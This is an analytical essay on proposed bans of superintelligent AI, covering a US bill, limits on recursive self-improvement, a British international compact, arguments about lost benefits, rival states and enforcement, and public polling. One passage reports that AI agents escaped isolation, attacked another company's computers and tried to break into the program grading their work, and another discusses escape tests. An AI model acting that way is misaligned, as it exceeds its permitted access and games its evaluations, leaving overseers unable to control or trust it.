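In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with "precursor" traits listed in the bill. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it.

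A November article in Reason magazine objected that the ban would criminalize today's AI. Whether that is right depends on which half of the ban one tests. If superintelligence is defined as in the 2025 statement, existing models do not qualify. They outperform experts at many tasks, but Anthropic does not claim that its models can replace all of its researchers, let alone outperform everyone at nearly everything.

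The precursor half is more exposed to the objection. A precursor has to appear before a system is superintelligent, or the rule would come too late to be useful. This summer OpenAI's agents escaped isolation, attacked another company's computers and, in Amodei's account, tried to break into the program that graded their work. Any list of warning signs that included escaping human control would probably cover the models behind those agents. So the objection probably describes a precursor ban's effect correctly. It is weaker as an argument against the ban, since supporters could answer that they meant to cover models that have already broken out of their developer's systems.

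Legislatures would still have to say when a system has a trait. Suppose evaluators give a model 100 chances to escape from a sealed computer and it succeeds in three. Its developer will say that it usually fails, while a regulator will say that it can escape. A legislature that leaves the threshold success rate out of the law lets whoever runs the test choose it, as the EU did with nudification filters. But developers will aim just below any threshold the law sets.

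In November Casar named a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban would be narrower than one on all superintelligence, but it may affect more of what companies do now. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, and METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI.

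A ban on any use of AI in AI research would therefore stop ordinary work, including a programmer's use of a chatbot to fix a bug. A ban only on research with no human involvement would be easy to evade by keeping one person involved. A rule between the two would require measuring how much of the work AI was doing, and METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic showed how hard that is. Amodei proposes a version of the same idea, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the September essay says that companies must pursue the process "very carefully, if at all". The industry and its critics may be closest on this point.

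#### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Most of that list is about how to run AI systems. The principle behind it could go further, because a country that took "always" literally would have to forbid any system too capable for people to control. Burnham has not named such a system, and has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. Many governments could sign a compact of this kind, partly because it leaves them free to disagree about what they would refuse.

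### The case against a ban

Amodei argues against stopping because people would lose the benefits and some states would carry on. Anyone drafting a ban also has to consider that it might not work.

#### Lost benefits

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Delaying AI also harms people, though nobody can identify them in advance.

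A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of disaster to save lives overall. Suppose delaying advanced AI by a year leads to 10 million deaths that better medicine would have prevented, about a sixth of all deaths worldwide in a year. Suppose also that the feared disaster would kill all 8 billion people alive. The delay then prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 10 million in 8 billion, or 1 in 800.

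Given these figures, someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that waiting would not reduce it, can reject the delay. Amodei cannot easily do so, because the September essay argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". That argument supports a long delay, and by itself it would favour a temporary ban as much as voluntary pacing.

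Supporters of a ban add that most of the benefits may not need superintelligence. The 2025 statement would still allow narrower tools, including those that help find drugs. Nobody knows how far weaker systems can go, so it is uncertain how much medicine would lose. Under a permanent ban, the lost benefits would also add up every year, while the reduction in risk would not.

#### Rival states

The second argument is that a ban in one country would leave another to build the technology. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build it first, and estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by at most six to twelve months in most cases. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot" (Condon).

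The two men disagree about the size of the lead, which matters because it determines how long a country can delay and still stay ahead. A country with a large lead can wait. One with a six-month lead can delay for six weeks, but a ban lasting until scientists reached a consensus would probably use up the whole lead. Most serious proposals for a ban therefore include an agreement between countries. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts on safety. This starts to build the trust that a treaty would need, but it is still far from a treaty.

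Mowshowitz accepts the worry about China but replies that the United States has other ways to slow it, such as tighter export controls on advanced chips, which Amodei also supports. If the controls work, they weaken the argument against a ban, because American companies could wait for as long as the controls delay China. The controls would also make it harder to persuade China to sign any agreement.

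As a subject for a treaty, frontier AI looks more like autonomous weapons than blinding lasers, and it involves far more money than either.

#### Enforcement

An inspector can find a data centre the size of a small town more easily than a laboratory editing embryos. Rules based on computing power take advantage of this, since training a very large model takes a great many chips. But such rules become less effective as methods improve. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below California's threshold, and about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four.

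A legislature could lower the limit each year, but doing so would catch more harmless projects. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. People usually cite this slowness as a reason not to rely on legislation. It can also support an early ban, because lawmakers who can't keep up with each new model have more reason to decide in advance what to prohibit.

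A ban would not have to be perfect, because a company that had to hide its purpose could not raise billions of dollars from the public or openly recruit the best researchers. Anthropic's share offering in November raised $81 billion. A ban would work least well against governments, which can pay for secret projects, so the argument about enforcement leads back to the argument about rivals.

### What the public says about who should decide

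Pollsters have often asked about AI regulation but rarely about who should decide whether a capability is built. In the most relevant survey, which the Future of Life Institute commissioned shortly before it published its statement, 2,000 American adults answered questions about superhuman AI in September and October 2025. The institute reported that 64 per cent thought developers should not build it until they had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it, and that 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

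The institute campaigns for a ban, so its wording needs scrutiny. The 64 per cent combines people who would accept superhuman AI after a convincing safety case with people who would refuse it whatever the evidence. Quoting the combined figure as support for a ban means counting people who may only want better tests.

British results have the same ambiguity. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults for another campaign group, ControlAI. Sixty per cent favoured outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans", and 87 per cent favoured a law requiring developers to prove that their systems were safe before release. Many people evidently favoured both, although a requirement to prove safety would be of little use for systems that were already banned. Only 9 per cent trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

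Gallup's survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project is a useful check because the sponsor is a think tank that wants America to stay ahead in AI. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two priorities for government. Eighty per cent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred developing it as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. When asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72 per cent chose independent experts.

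That last answer concerns who should do the testing, and is compatible with any view about who should grant permission. Trust in the obvious candidates for granting it is low. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 62 per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. All four surveys took place before the incidents and pauses of 2026.
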